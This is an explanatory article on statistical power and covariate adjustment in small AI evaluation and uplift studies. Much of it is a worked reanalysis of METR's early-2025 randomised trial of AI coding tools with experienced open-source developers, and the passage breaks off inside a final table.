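# Statistical precision and covariate adjustment in small AI evaluation and uplift studies

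## Why small comparisons are imprecise and what a covariate can do

Covariate adjustment is a statistical technique for making an experiment's estimate more precise without adding participants. Before the experiment, researchers record facts such as how skilled each person is or how hard each task looks, then use them to account for part of the variation in the results. This is relevant to AI because some experiments on AI systems use only a few dozen people, tasks or questions, and estimates from samples that small are noisy.

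A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without the system, then compare the results. In a model comparison, two AI models answer the same test questions without human participants, and the result is the difference between their average scores. Both kinds of study aim to estimate a treatment effect, which is the average difference in outcome caused by the condition being tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word "uplift" implies an improvement, although a treatment effect can also be zero or negative.

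### Why the samples stay small

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about uplift studies they had run or were running. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology or biological risk. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000.

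Cost is one limit on whom researchers can recruit. One interviewee who studied AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Security researchers most want to study would-be attackers but cannot recruit them, so they use students or professionals instead. Some teams also deliberately choose a smaller, more uniform group to reduce variance or dropout.

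Recruiting for longer can enlarge the sample, but the AI system may change in the meantime. An interviewee working on cybersecurity described a model that began to refuse many more requests after an update, when the team no longer had access to the earlier version. A three-month study that spanned such an update would pool participants who had used different tools. Researchers would also have to recruit new participants to repeat the study with a newer model, whereas they could reuse a set of test questions.

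Model comparisons are much easier to repeat, but the number of questions in the test limits the sample size. HumanEval, a widely used test of Python programming, has 164 questions.

### How noisy a forty-person trial is

Suppose that 20 people do a task with an AI system and 20 do it without, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. Even if the system made no difference at all, the two averages would almost never match, since 20 people picked by lot are never exactly as able as the other 20. The standard error measures how far the estimated difference would typically stray from its average if the researchers could repeat the study many times. For two groups of n people each, with standard deviation σ:

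SE = σ × √(2/n) = 15 × √(2/20) ≈ 4.7 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is about 9.3 points here. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. If the group with AI scored 8 points higher, the interval would run from about −1 to 17 points, so the researchers could not rule out either no effect or an effect larger than one standard deviation.

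Power is the probability that a study produces a statistically significant result (at the usual 5% level, an interval that excludes zero) when the true effect has a given size. If the AI system really adds 10 points, this trial has a power of about 56%. The minimum detectable effect is the true effect at which power reaches a stated level, usually 80%. It equals about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for 80% power), or 13.3 points here. This figure is slightly too low. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, found by simulation that the formula needs one extra person per group to reach the intended power. With that correction, the minimum detectable effect for 40 people is closer to 13.6 points.

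Low power also distorts significant results. In this trial, only differences larger than 9.3 points are statistically significant. If the true effect is 5 points, about 18% of such trials will find a significant difference, and every one that finds a benefit will overestimate it, reporting nearly twice the true effect or more.

By the same arithmetic, the median study in the interviews, with 110 participants, would have a minimum detectable effect of a little over half a standard deviation if split into two equal groups. Kelly and colleagues advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations where no better benchmark exists. At 80% power, that takes roughly 200 to 350 people at the 5% level, and roughly 330 to 590 at the stricter 0.5% level they recommend for novel claims. Paskov and colleagues note that the difficulties practitioners raised concerned what a study measures and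 how far its result generalises, rather than statistical estimation. Those may well be the harder problems, but the median study is also too small to reliably detect effects of the size Kelly and colleagues advise planning for.

A test's questions are not usually a random sample from anything, so applying this reasoning to model comparisons takes one more step. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as if they came from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions, which makes the score an estimate of an underlying skill. By its formula, a score of 84% on HumanEval's 164 questions has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. For two models at about that level, analysed as if they had answered separate sets of questions, the minimum detectable difference is around 11 points. Analysing the difference between the models' scores on each question usually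 gives a more precise estimate. *MedHELM* (2025), which evaluated nine models on medical tasks, used such differences and the same 2.8 multiplier, and its minimum detectable effects still varied about tenfold between benchmarks, from 0.008 to 0.087 in the score's own units.

Models also add some noise, because most generate text partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for analysing test scores, a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

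### What a covariate removes

Suppose all 40 people in the earlier example took a short skills test before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. Random assignment equalizes the groups' average skill only over many repeated assignments, so the groups in a single trial can still differ. With 20 people per group, the average test scores will differ by more than half a standard deviation in about one trial in nine.

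Such a gap, called chance imbalance, affects the result. If test scores correlate at 0.6 with task scores, each standard deviation on the test corresponds to 0.6 × 15 = 9 points on the task. A group that starts half a standard deviation ahead will finish about 4.5 points ahead for reasons unrelated to AI.

Chance imbalance between the groups adds noise to a randomised study's estimate but does not bias it in the statistical sense. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Covariate Adjustment*, a guide from a research network for experiments in politics and governance, explains that the plain difference between group averages is already unbiased, because chance imbalances cancel out over repetitions. Adjusting for a covariate helps each study's estimate land closer to the average over those repetitions, which matters to researchers who can run only one study.

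A covariate, in this sense, is a characteristic of a person, task or question that is fixed before assignment. The usual way to adjust for one is a linear regression:

Y = α + βZ + γX + ε

Here Y is a participant's outcome, Z is 1 for people with AI access and 0 for people without, X is the covariate, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient β is the estimate of the treatment effect. Fitting the equation by least squares amounts to a simple correction:

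adjusted difference = raw difference − γ × (difference in average X between the groups)

If the AI group finished 12 points ahead but started half a standard deviation ahead on the skills test, the adjusted estimate is 12 − 4.5 = 7.5 points. If the other group had started ahead by that amount instead, the adjusted estimate would be 12 + 4.5 = 16.5 points.

How much precision this buys depends on the correlation ρ between covariate and outcome within the groups. The covariate predicts a fraction ρ² of the outcome's variance, the explained share, and adjustment removes that fraction of the noise. With N people in two equal groups, the large-sample variance of the adjusted estimate is

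Var(β) ≈ (4σ²/N) × (1 − ρ²)

Borm and colleagues derive the factor 1 − ρ² for outcomes and covariates that follow a joint normal distribution. Fisher (2023), in *A Rule of Thumb for the Power Gain due to Covariate Adjustment*, uses the whole expression. The factor is the relative efficiency, which is the variance of the adjusted estimate divided by the variance of the unadjusted estimate. A value below 1 means that adjustment improved precision.

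In the 40-person trial, the unadjusted variance is 4 × 15² / 40 = 22.5. The skills test accounts for 36% of it, or 8.1, which leaves 14.4. Adjusting for the test reduces the standard error from 4.7 to 3.8 points and the minimum detectable effect from 13.3 to 10.6 points. Without the test, the researchers would have needed about 62 people to get the same precision. Adjustment also raises the chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points from 56% to 75%.

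| Correlation with outcome | Explained share | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Unadjusted sample with equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.7 | 13.3 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 4.5 | 12.7 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 3.8 | 10.6 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 2.8 | 8.0 | 111 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so it rises steeply as the correlation increases. Using a covariate with a correlation of 0.3, which many researchers would consider good, is equivalent to adding four people. At 0.8, it is equivalent to adding 71. *Unbiased variance reduction in randomized experiments* (2019) gives a similar relationship. With a correlation of 0.6, the confidence interval is about 20% shorter, which would otherwise take one and a half times the sample.

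EGAP also uses simulated data to check that adjustment adds no bias and reduces noise. The simulation has 2,000 subjects, a true effect of exactly 1, and four background variables that help predict the outcome (schooling, age, access to television and possession of an identity card). Over 10,000 random assignments, the unadjusted estimates averaged 1.0008 with a standard error of 0.121, and the adjusted estimates averaged 1.0003 with a standard error of 0.093. Squaring the ratio of the standard errors gives a relative efficiency of about 0.59, close to that of the skills test above. The formula is most reliable in samples this large. In a small sample, the regression has to estimate γ from the same few people, and each further covariate uses up a little more of the data.

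The formula has other conditions. Fisher assumes that the treatment shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount, and Borm and colleagues assume that the covariate predicts the outcome equally well in both groups.

The bigger difficulty in practice is probably that nobody knows ρ when planning the study. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (2025) describes the likely gain as often hard to determine at the design stage. Medical researchers can sometimes estimate ρ from earlier patients' records. For a planned arthritis trial, Borm and colleagues took a correlation of 0.7 from the records of 365 patients, which reduced the required sample from 126 to 64. A team testing a new model on a newly written task has no such records, and if its guess at ρ is too high, its study will be too small.

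Researchers should commit to a covariate before seeing any outcomes, and adjust for it even if the groups turn out to be perfectly balanced on it. With perfect balance, the adjusted and unadjusted estimates are the same, but as EGAP explains, the unadjusted standard error will tend to be larger because it allows for imbalances that could have happened and that the regression would have corrected.

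### Which variables qualify

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) recommends adjusting for prognostic covariates, which are those likely to be associated with the outcome. It distinguishes these from "predictive" covariates, which identify the people more likely to benefit from treatment. "Effect modifier" is a less confusing name for the second kind, since prognostic covariates also predict the outcome.

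Years of laboratory experience would be prognostic in a biology study if experienced people did better whether or not they had AI. Familiarity with chatbots looks more like an effect modifier. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete newcomer to gain little from AI access, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Many variables will be both. How much a covariate improves the precision of the average effect depends on how well it predicts the outcome.

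Testing whether the effect differs between groups requires a much larger sample, about four times as large according to Kelly and colleagues. If the 40-person trial is split into 20 newcomers and 20 experienced users, each group's effect estimate comes from only ten people per condition. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 9.5 points, twice that of the overall effect, so the groups' effects would have to differ by nearly 27 points for the trial to detect the difference reliably. Adjusting for experience can make the main estimate more precise in a study of this size, but the study is unlikely to establish who benefits most.

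A covariate is something researchers measure before assignment. Later measurements, such as the number of prompts a participant sent or the time they spent on the task, don't qualify, however well they predict the outcome. AI access may have changed them, so adjusting for them can subtract part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

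## The time forecast as a difficulty score in METR's early-2025 developer trial

A study that uses new tasks has no earlier records of how hard each task is. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, dealt with this in its trial of AI coding tools by asking 16 software developers to forecast how long each of their tasks would take. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, and used the forecast as a difficulty score in the analysis.

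*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. A simple comparison of average times gives a 34% increase. Adjusting for the time forecasts accounts for part of the gap between the two estimates. It also made the 19% estimate more precise, though probably by less than the forecasts' correlation with actual times would suggest.

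### How the trial worked

The developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real work their project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and METR asked them to split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks.

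For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take without AI and how long it would take with AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed. METR randomised 25 early tasks in blocks instead, but soon abandoned that scheme. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they expected no benefit. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose the order of their tasks and reported how many minutes each had taken, including any revisions after another programmer reviewed the code.

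METR randomised tasks rather than people, so the developers' abilities affected both conditions about equally, and adjusting for each developer's general skill would have removed little noise. The tasks ranged from minutes to hours of work, and chance alone decided how many of the long ones fell in each condition, so the most useful covariate in a design like this is one that describes the task.

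A developer who forecasts 90 minutes has presumably considered how big the job is, how well they know that part of the code and how fast they usually work. The researchers could have measured each of these separately, but each measure would have added another coefficient to estimate. The forecast is much like a composite score whose weights the developer chose informally.

Forecasts can be wrong on average and still be good covariates. The developers wrongly expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. But they were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. In the first version of the paper, Becker and colleagues report correlations with actual times of 0.59 for the no-AI forecasts and 0.64 for the with-AI forecasts.

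### From log times to a percentage

The main analysis fits this equation by least squares:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of its time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The natural logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the equation describes AI as multiplying a task's time by some factor rather than adding a fixed number of minutes. That is more plausible when some tasks take ten times as long as others. The logarithms also keep a few very long tasks from dominating the estimate.

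The coefficient δ describes how actual times scale with forecasts. If δ is 1, a task with twice the forecast takes twice as long on average, and if δ is 0, the forecasts do not help predict actual times. β is the difference in average log time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks with the same forecast. The intercept α captures any general optimism in the forecasts, so if every task took 20% longer than its forecast, α would rise and β would stay the same.

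The researchers convert β to a percentage by calculating exp(β) − 1. The estimate of β is about 0.172, and exp(0.172) is 1.188, a slowdown of 18.8%. Its standard error is about 0.080, so the interval for β runs from 0.016 to 0.329. Converting both ends gives 1.6% to 39.0%. The interval extends slightly further above 18.8% than below it because the same increase in β adds more percentage points when β is higher.

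This conversion assumes that AI changes the ordinary mean and the geometric mean of task times by the same proportion. Becker and colleagues define their target as the ratio of average times with and without AI, but β compares average logs. Converting an average log back into minutes gives the geometric mean, which a few very long tasks affect much less than they affect the ordinary mean. Suppose that two tasks take 60 minutes each without AI, and two similar tasks take 30 and 150 minutes with it. The ordinary mean rises by 50%, from 60 to 90 minutes, while the geometric mean rises by 12%, from 60 to about 67 minutes.

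The two measures agree if the noise ε has the same distribution in both conditions. Average time then equals the geometric mean times the average of exp(ε), and the latter factor cancels in the ratio of the two conditions' average times. The paper's stated condition is that ε is independent of both AI access and the forecast. If AI makes times more variable as well as longer, the factor does not cancel and exp(β) − 1 understates the change in average time.

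Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an independent researcher's reanalysis of METR's public data, found slightly more variable times with AI. After adjustment for the forecast, log times had a standard deviation of 0.66 on AI-allowed tasks and 0.60 on the others. If the logs are normally distributed, the ratio of average times is larger than exp(β) by a factor of

exp((0.66² − 0.60²)/2) ≈ 1.04

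which turns a slowdown of 19% into one of about 23%. Chance could easily produce a difference in spread this small with so few tasks, so the data do not settle whether AI made times less predictable.

The timing of the forecasts matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose METR had randomly assigned each task to a condition first and then asked for a single forecast under that condition. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, so their forecasts for AI-allowed tasks would have been about 24% lower. The regression would then have compared AI-allowed tasks with easier tasks from the other group. With δ between 0.8 and 1, a range consistent with Lijo's figures, the developers' optimism alone would have raised the estimated slowdown from 19% to about 50%.

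### Why the plain averages show 34%

Becker and colleagues attribute the gap between the 34% and 19% slowdown estimates to chance imbalance. The developers had forecast that, without AI, the AI-allowed tasks would take an average of 116 minutes and the others 106 minutes, a difference of about 9%. If actual times are proportional to forecasts, dividing 1.34 by 1.09 removes the imbalance and leaves a slowdown of about 23%. This is still larger than 19%, so the imbalance explains only part of the gap.

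The remaining gap comes from the choice of measure. The 34% is a ratio of ordinary means, whereas the 19% is a ratio of geometric means. Lijo calculated both measures with and without the forecast:

| Measure | Without the forecast | Adjusted for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of ordinary means | +33.7% (8.7 to 64.4) | +24.0% (0.4 to 53.2) |
| Ratio of geometric means | +23.0% (0.8 to 50.0) | +18.8% (−0.2 to 41.6) |

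The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals from a method that allows for differences between developers, so the interval for 18.8% is wider than METR's. How much of the gap comes from imbalance depends on the order of the two steps. Adjusting the ordinary means first reduces the slowdown from 34% to 24%, and switching to geometric means then reduces it to 19%. Measured in logs, the adjustment accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap in this order and less than a third in the reverse order.

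Both measures are legitimate. A manager who wants to know how many extra hours a team will spend needs the ratio of ordinary means, which Lijo recommends. The best estimate from these data is about 24%. The geometric mean better reflects a typical task, and its estimate is less sensitive to a few tasks that went badly. METR defined its target as the ratio of ordinary means, but its headline estimate equals that ratio only if the noise is the same in both conditions.

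The imbalance in forecasts arose by chance. Random assignment would produce a gap at least this large about 28% of the time (p = 0.28). Becker and colleagues describe it as no meaningful difference and take it as a sign that the randomisation worked. It did, but the imbalance still moved the ratio of ordinary means by ten percentage points. If the researchers had adjusted only for covariates with a statistically significant imbalance, they would have left out the forecast. A test of imbalance does not measure how strongly a covariate predicts the outcome.

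The paper compares its main estimate with four alternatives. The first is the ratio of ordinary means. The second is the log regression without any forecast, which gives the 23% in the table. The third replaces the no-AI forecast with the with-AI forecast. This covariate is also legitimate because developers made both forecasts before the coin flip, but it mixes a task's difficulty with how much the developer expected AI to help. The fourth keeps the no-AI forecast and adds developer fixed effects (a separate intercept for each developer). Becker and colleagues describe the results as similar. All the estimates show that AI slowed developers down, but they differ in size, with 34% nearly twice 19%.

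Changing the estimator or adding covariates cannot remove uncertainty about the outcomes themselves. For 27 tasks, nobody had reviewed the code by the end of the study, so the researchers filled in the average revision time for each condition. When they instead assumed an hour of revisions in one condition and none in the other, the estimated slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour.

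### How much precision the forecasts added

Squaring the correlation of 0.59 suggests that the forecasts explain about 35% of the variance in task times, almost the same share as the skills test in the 40-person example. Without adjusting for the forecasts, the trial would have needed about 377 tasks instead of 246 to reach the same precision.

This is only a rough guide, because the researchers calculated the correlation in minutes and the regression uses logs. A few very long tasks can raise or lower a correlation in minutes, and taking logs reduces their influence.

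The intervals in the table show the gain in precision more directly. For the ratio of geometric means, the adjusted interval is 12% narrower than the unadjusted one on the log scale, which corresponds to 23% less variance. The relative efficiency is therefore about 0.77, so adjusting for the forecasts improved precision about as much as adding roughly 70 tasks would have. For the ratio of ordinary means, the adjusted interval is slightly wider, so adjustment gained no precision, though it moved the estimate from 34% to 24%. With only 16 developers, the interval widths are uncertain, and the true gains could be somewhat larger or smaller.

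A more precise estimate can be less statistically significant. On the geometric measure, the unadjusted interval in the table excludes zero, but the narrower adjusted interval just includes it, because the adjustment reduced the estimate by more than it reduced the margin of error. The main reason to commit to the covariate in advance is that an analyst who chose between the two estimates after seeing the results could pick the significant one.

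Even with the forecasts, the trial could reliably detect only large effects. Lijo puts the trial's minimum detectable effect at about 25%, and estimates that detecting a 10% slowdown would take about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers. With a standard error of 0.080, an estimated slowdown has to reach 17% to be statistically significant. If AI slowed these developers by 10%, the trial had about a one in five chance of finding a significant slowdown, and any significant estimate would have overstated it. The published estimate of 19% is just above the threshold, so the true slowdown is more likely to be smaller than 19% than larger, unless there were other reasons to expect a large one.

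The regression's other requirements seem to hold reasonably well. One is that the forecast predicts times equally well in both conditions. When Lijo let δ differ between the conditions, the estimated difference was 0.06, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.23.

### When one developer does many tasks

The day after the paper came out, Recht (2025), a computer scientist, argued in a blog post that its error bars could not be trusted. He rewrote the regression so that a task's time equals the developer's forecast multiplied by a speed-up for the condition and a random "fudge factor". The standard errors in the paper's first version were valid only if the fudge factors were independent and had the same variance. The formula also gives every developer the same speed-up. Recht thought these assumptions were not believable when 16 people did about 15 tasks each in an order they chose themselves. A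 developer may get tired after several tasks in a row, or get better with an unfamiliar tool.

This criticism combines several problems that affect the estimate in different ways. The simplest is that some developers may take longer than they forecast on every task. Their tasks then share some noise, so 15 tasks from one person carry less information than 15 tasks from 15 people.

In this trial, shared slowness mostly cancels out. If all of developer j's log times are higher by an amount aⱼ, the estimate of β shifts by

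aⱼ × (j's share of AI-allowed tasks − j's share of the other tasks)

Suppose a developer always takes twice as long as forecast, which adds 0.69 to each log time. If they did 9 of the 136 AI-allowed tasks and 7 of the other 110, they would move the estimated slowdown by about a fifth of a percentage point. If METR had instead given AI to eight developers for all their tasks and withheld it from the other eight, the same developer could have moved the estimate by about nine points.

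METR's reply to this part of the criticism is fairly strong. Becker and colleagues say they usually leave out developer fixed effects because these explain very little of the variation once the regression includes the forecast. A developer who knows they are slow gives longer forecasts, so the forecast already contains most of what a separate intercept would add. A revised version of the paper, published later in July 2025, also compared several ways to calculate the interval. Standard errors clustered by developer, which allow one person's tasks to have correlated errors, were similar to the default ones. A bootstrap that resampled developers, and then tasks within each developer, gave somewhat wider intervals.

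The published interval of 1.6% to 39.0% may already use clustered standard errors, since Lijo reproduced it exactly by clustering. However, the revised paper names HC3 standard errors as its default, which let the amount of noise vary between tasks but treat the tasks as independent. The choice hardly matters here, because treating all 246 tasks as independent, with Lijo's standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.60, also gives a standard error of 0.080.

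Recht's other point is that AI may help some developers and hinder others. Developer fixed effects do not address this, because a separate intercept for each developer allows for differences in general speed but still assumes the same AI effect for everyone. In *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a statistics teaching page based on METR's data, Reinhart (2025) asks students to consider a model in which the effect varies between developers.

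Whether this variation matters depends on the question. METR chose these 16 developers and then randomised their tasks one by one. If the question is how AI affected these developers on these tasks, the only randomness comes from the task assignments, which were independent. The differences between developers are fixed, and the average effect already includes them. Becker and colleagues make this argument when they say that clustering is not necessarily appropriate for their design.

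Most readers want to know about experienced developers in general. Those 16 people are then a sample, and a different 16 would have had a different average effect. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect between developers, in log units, and J the number of developers. If each does a similar number of tasks, and the 16 resemble a random sample of developers, then

variance for developers in general ≈ SE² + τ²/J

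SE is the standard error for the developers in the trial. Suppose that τ is 0.2, so that with an average slowdown of 19%, about two thirds of developers have true effects between a 3% speed-up and a 45% slowdown. Then

0.080² + 0.2²/16 = 0.0064 + 0.0025 = 0.0089

For developers like these 16 in general, the standard error rises from 0.080 to 0.094 and the interval widens to about −1% to +43%. That interval includes zero, so the trial no longer shows that AI slows such developers. The interval for the 16 developers themselves is still 2% to 39%.

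Covariate adjustment reduces only the first term of this formula, because the forecasts measure task difficulty and the second term comes from sampling only 16 developers. With τ at 0.2, removing 35% of the noise in task times would reduce the total variance by only about 28%. Differences between developers may therefore partly explain why Lijo's intervals show a gain of 23%. Even if each developer did an unlimited number of tasks, the standard error for developers in general would still be 0.05, so a trial that aims to generalise should spend its money on recruiting more developers.

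The value of 0.2 is hypothetical, and the trial provides little information about the real one. Becker and colleagues report that 75% of developers were slower with AI, but this is weak evidence that the effect varied, because each developer's estimate comes from about 15 tasks and has a standard error of roughly 0.32. Even if AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%, noise alone would make about 30% of them appear faster with AI.

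Lijo estimated the uncertainty between developers directly with a jackknife, which leaves out one developer at a time and recalculates the result. The adjusted interval runs from −0.2% to 41.6%, close to the hypothetical one. It implies a standard error of only 0.082, so most of the extra width comes from a larger multiplier (2.13 instead of 1.96) that allows for having just 16 developers. This suggests that τ is below 0.2, but a standard error estimated from 16 people is too rough to rule out 0.2 or more.

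A simulation in the same paper shows how much the method can matter when the effect varies a lot between workers. It had 16 workers with 15 tasks each, and the effect had a standard deviation of 0.3 between workers. The 95% intervals that treated tasks as independent contained the true effect only 88% of the time, compared with 91% when whole workers were resampled and 95% with the jackknife. Recht's general concern is therefore justified for a trial of this size. The correction to METR's interval was small, but it moved the lower end from just above zero to just below it.

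The effect could also vary between tasks, but the trial provides almost no information about how much. Each task was done only once, so nobody observed the same task with and without AI. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

Recht's point about the order of tasks is the hardest to answer, because it concerns bias as well as the width of the interval. If developers tended to do the tasks without AI first, while they were fresh, AI would look slower than it is. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. They did check for learning, and found a similar slowdown after dropping up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks. Adjusting for order would not solve the problem, because developers chose the order after they knew each task's condition.

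Recht concluded that this design cannot produce a precise estimate of the speed-up, and that METR should report simple averages and release its data. METR has since released the data, which made the later reanalyses possible. Recht's preference for simple averages seems wrong for this trial, because they give 34% and don't account for the AI-allowed tasks having longer forecasts from the start. The adjusted figure requires more assumptions, but the most important one, that the forecasts came before the coin flips, follows from how METR ran the trial.

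These intervals don't account for changes in the tools since the trial. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and Becker and colleagues caution that their result provides little evidence about later models or about programmers working on small or unfamiliar projects. METR (2026) started a follow-up trial with newer tools in August 2025 but considers its results an unreliable guide to the current effect. The 19% estimate therefore applies to early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code very well.

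## Many covariates or one composite score in a simulated trial of fifty people

Before each task in METR's trial, a developer summarized what they knew about it in one forecast. Most research teams instead record many facts about their participants, such as years of experience, qualifications and familiarity with chatbots, and could add each one to the regression as its own covariate. A few extra covariates add almost no noise to the estimated effect in a large trial, but in a small one each adds a little, so it has to explain enough of the outcome to offset that noise.

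In *Leveraging Historical Data for High-Dimensional Regression Adjustment, a Composite Covariate Approach*, Branders, Pereira and colleagues (2021) calculated how many covariates to adjust for in early clinical trials, which often have few patients and many measurements of each. They also showed that combining the covariates into one score, with weights taken from earlier data, avoids most of the loss of precision that comes from adjusting for each one separately.

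### What each covariate costs

The unadjusted estimate has variance σ²/S, where σ² is the variance of outcomes within the groups and S = Σ(Zᵢ − Z̄)² measures how much treatment assignment varies between people. With n people in two equal groups, S is n/4, which gives the 4σ²/n of the 40-person trial. Adding p covariates to the regression changes the variance to

Var(adjusted) = σ²(1 − ν) / [S(1 − R²)]

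Here ν is the explained share, and R² is the fraction of the variation in treatment assignment that the covariates predict in this sample. Multiplying by 1 − ν reflects the precision gained from adjustment, and dividing by 1 − R² reflects the first loss of precision.

This loss of precision comes from chance imbalance between the groups. If most of the experienced participants happen to land in the AI group, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of experience. Each added covariate is another chance for this to happen. When random assignment is regressed on p covariates in a study of n people, the average R² is p/(n − 1), so five covariates in a study of 20 people explain an average of 26% of the variation in assignment.

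The average cost is the average of 1/(1 − R²). To calculate it, Branders and colleagues assume that the covariates follow a joint normal distribution and that each person's values are independent of everyone else's. R² then follows a beta distribution with parameters p/2 and (n − p − 1)/2, for which the average of 1/(1 − R²) is (n − 3)/(n − p − 3). Multiplying this by the gain gives

relative efficiency = (n − 3)/(n − p − 3) × (1 − ν)

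For this to be below 1, (n − 3)(1 − ν) must be less than n − p − 3, which rearranges to

ν > p/(n − 3)

The table shows how much of the variance the covariates must explain before adjusting for them improves precision. The largest sample size is the median from Paskov and colleagues' interviews.

| People in the study | 1 covariate | 5 covariates | 10 covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 29% | 59% |
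| 50 | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| 110 | 1% | 5% | 9% |

In the 40-person trial, the penalty for adjusting for the skills test is a factor of 37/36, which raises the relative efficiency from 0.64 to 0.66. The large-sample formula was therefore good enough for one covariate.

The second drawback of adding covariates is that the remaining variance becomes harder to estimate. Researchers estimate it from the residuals, which have n − p − 2 degrees of freedom. With fewer degrees of freedom, the estimate is less reliable, so the confidence interval needs a larger multiplier from the t distribution. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is 2.10 with 18 degrees of freedom, 2.16 with 13 and 3.18 with 3. The relative efficiency formula omits this multiplier, so an adjustment that slightly reduces the variance under that formula can still widen the interval.

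Real covariates, such as whether someone holds a biology degree, are often far from normally distributed. The formula is then only an approximation, though probably a reasonable one. When researchers randomise a fixed number of people to each group, the average R² is p/(n − 1) whatever the distribution, so the average variance inflation factor is at least (n − 1)/(n − p − 1). For 20 people and five covariates, this lower bound is 1.36, compared with an average of 1.42 under normality. The derivation also assumes that the outcome depends linearly on the covariates and that the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

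The formula also helps with choosing covariates. If they are independent and equally useful, it is best to include all of them when each one's correlation with the outcome exceeds 1/√(n − 3), and none otherwise. That threshold is 0.15 for 50 people and 0.24 for 20. When covariates overlap, adding one to a model that already has p of them improves precision only if it explains more than 1/(n − p − 3) of the variance still unexplained. Branders and colleagues contrast this with the common rule of thumb of ten people per variable, which ignores how much the variables explain.

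### The simulation

Branders and colleagues simulated trials with 25 people in each group and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. They set the treatment effect so that an unadjusted analysis would have 80% power. The covariates together explained 50% of the variance. Each of the first ten explained 3% to 4%, later ones explained less and less, and those after the twentieth explained almost nothing. The researchers added covariates from most to least important.

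They compared this with a composite score. For each simulated trial, they generated 100 earlier records and fitted a ridge regression to them, a method that shrinks the weights towards zero to reduce overfitting. They then used the fitted weights to calculate one score for each of the 50 new people. The formula gives these relative efficiencies for their set-up:

| Covariates used | Explained share | Entered separately | Combined in an ideal score |
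|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 13 | 46% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 24 | 50% | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 50% | 1.38 | 0.51 |

With separate covariates, precision is best at 13 or 14 covariates and then gets worse. With 24 or more, the adjusted estimate is noisier than the unadjusted one, even though the covariates really explain half the variance. A rule of ten people per variable would have allowed only five covariates, which is too cautious when the covariates are this informative.

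In the simulations, power rose above 80% as the number of separate covariates increased, then fell. The formula gives a peak of about 90% with 13 covariates and a drop to about 65% with 30. With the composite score, power stayed high however many covariates went into it, because the regression estimated only one coefficient for them.

The last column of the table assumes perfect weights, and 100 records are too few to provide them. If the researchers had fitted 20 weights to 100 records by ordinary least squares, the score would explain about 40% of the variance instead of 50%, and the relative efficiency would be about 0.61. Ridge regression usually does somewhat better. Either way, adjusting for the score gives a more precise estimate in this example than adjusting for any number of separate covariates. Even a score that explained only 15% of the variance would give the same precision as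 20 separate covariates that explain 50%.

The simulation favours the composite because the earlier records came from the same process as the trial, which made the weights as relevant to the new people as to the old ones. A real team's earlier data would come from different people or a different task. The simulation also favours separate covariates, because researchers seldom know in advance which ones matter most.

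### An uplift study with twenty people

Suppose a team randomly assigns ten people to do a laboratory task with AI and ten to do it without. Scores have a standard deviation of 15 points within each group, as in the 40-person trial. Before assignment, participants answer five questions about their experience, and together the answers explain 30% of the variance in scores.

The five answers barely reach the break-even point of 5/17, or 29%. If the team enters them separately, the relative efficiency is 17/12 × 0.70 = 0.99. The larger t multiplier more than cancels this tiny gain, so the interval is about 2% wider than if the team had ignored the answers.

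Now suppose the team had combined the answers into one score before the study. The weights are not ideal, so the score explains 25% of the outcome variance instead of 30%. Its relative efficiency is 17/16 × 0.75 = 0.80, and the interval is about 10% narrower.

| Analysis | Explained share | Relative efficiency | t multiplier | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
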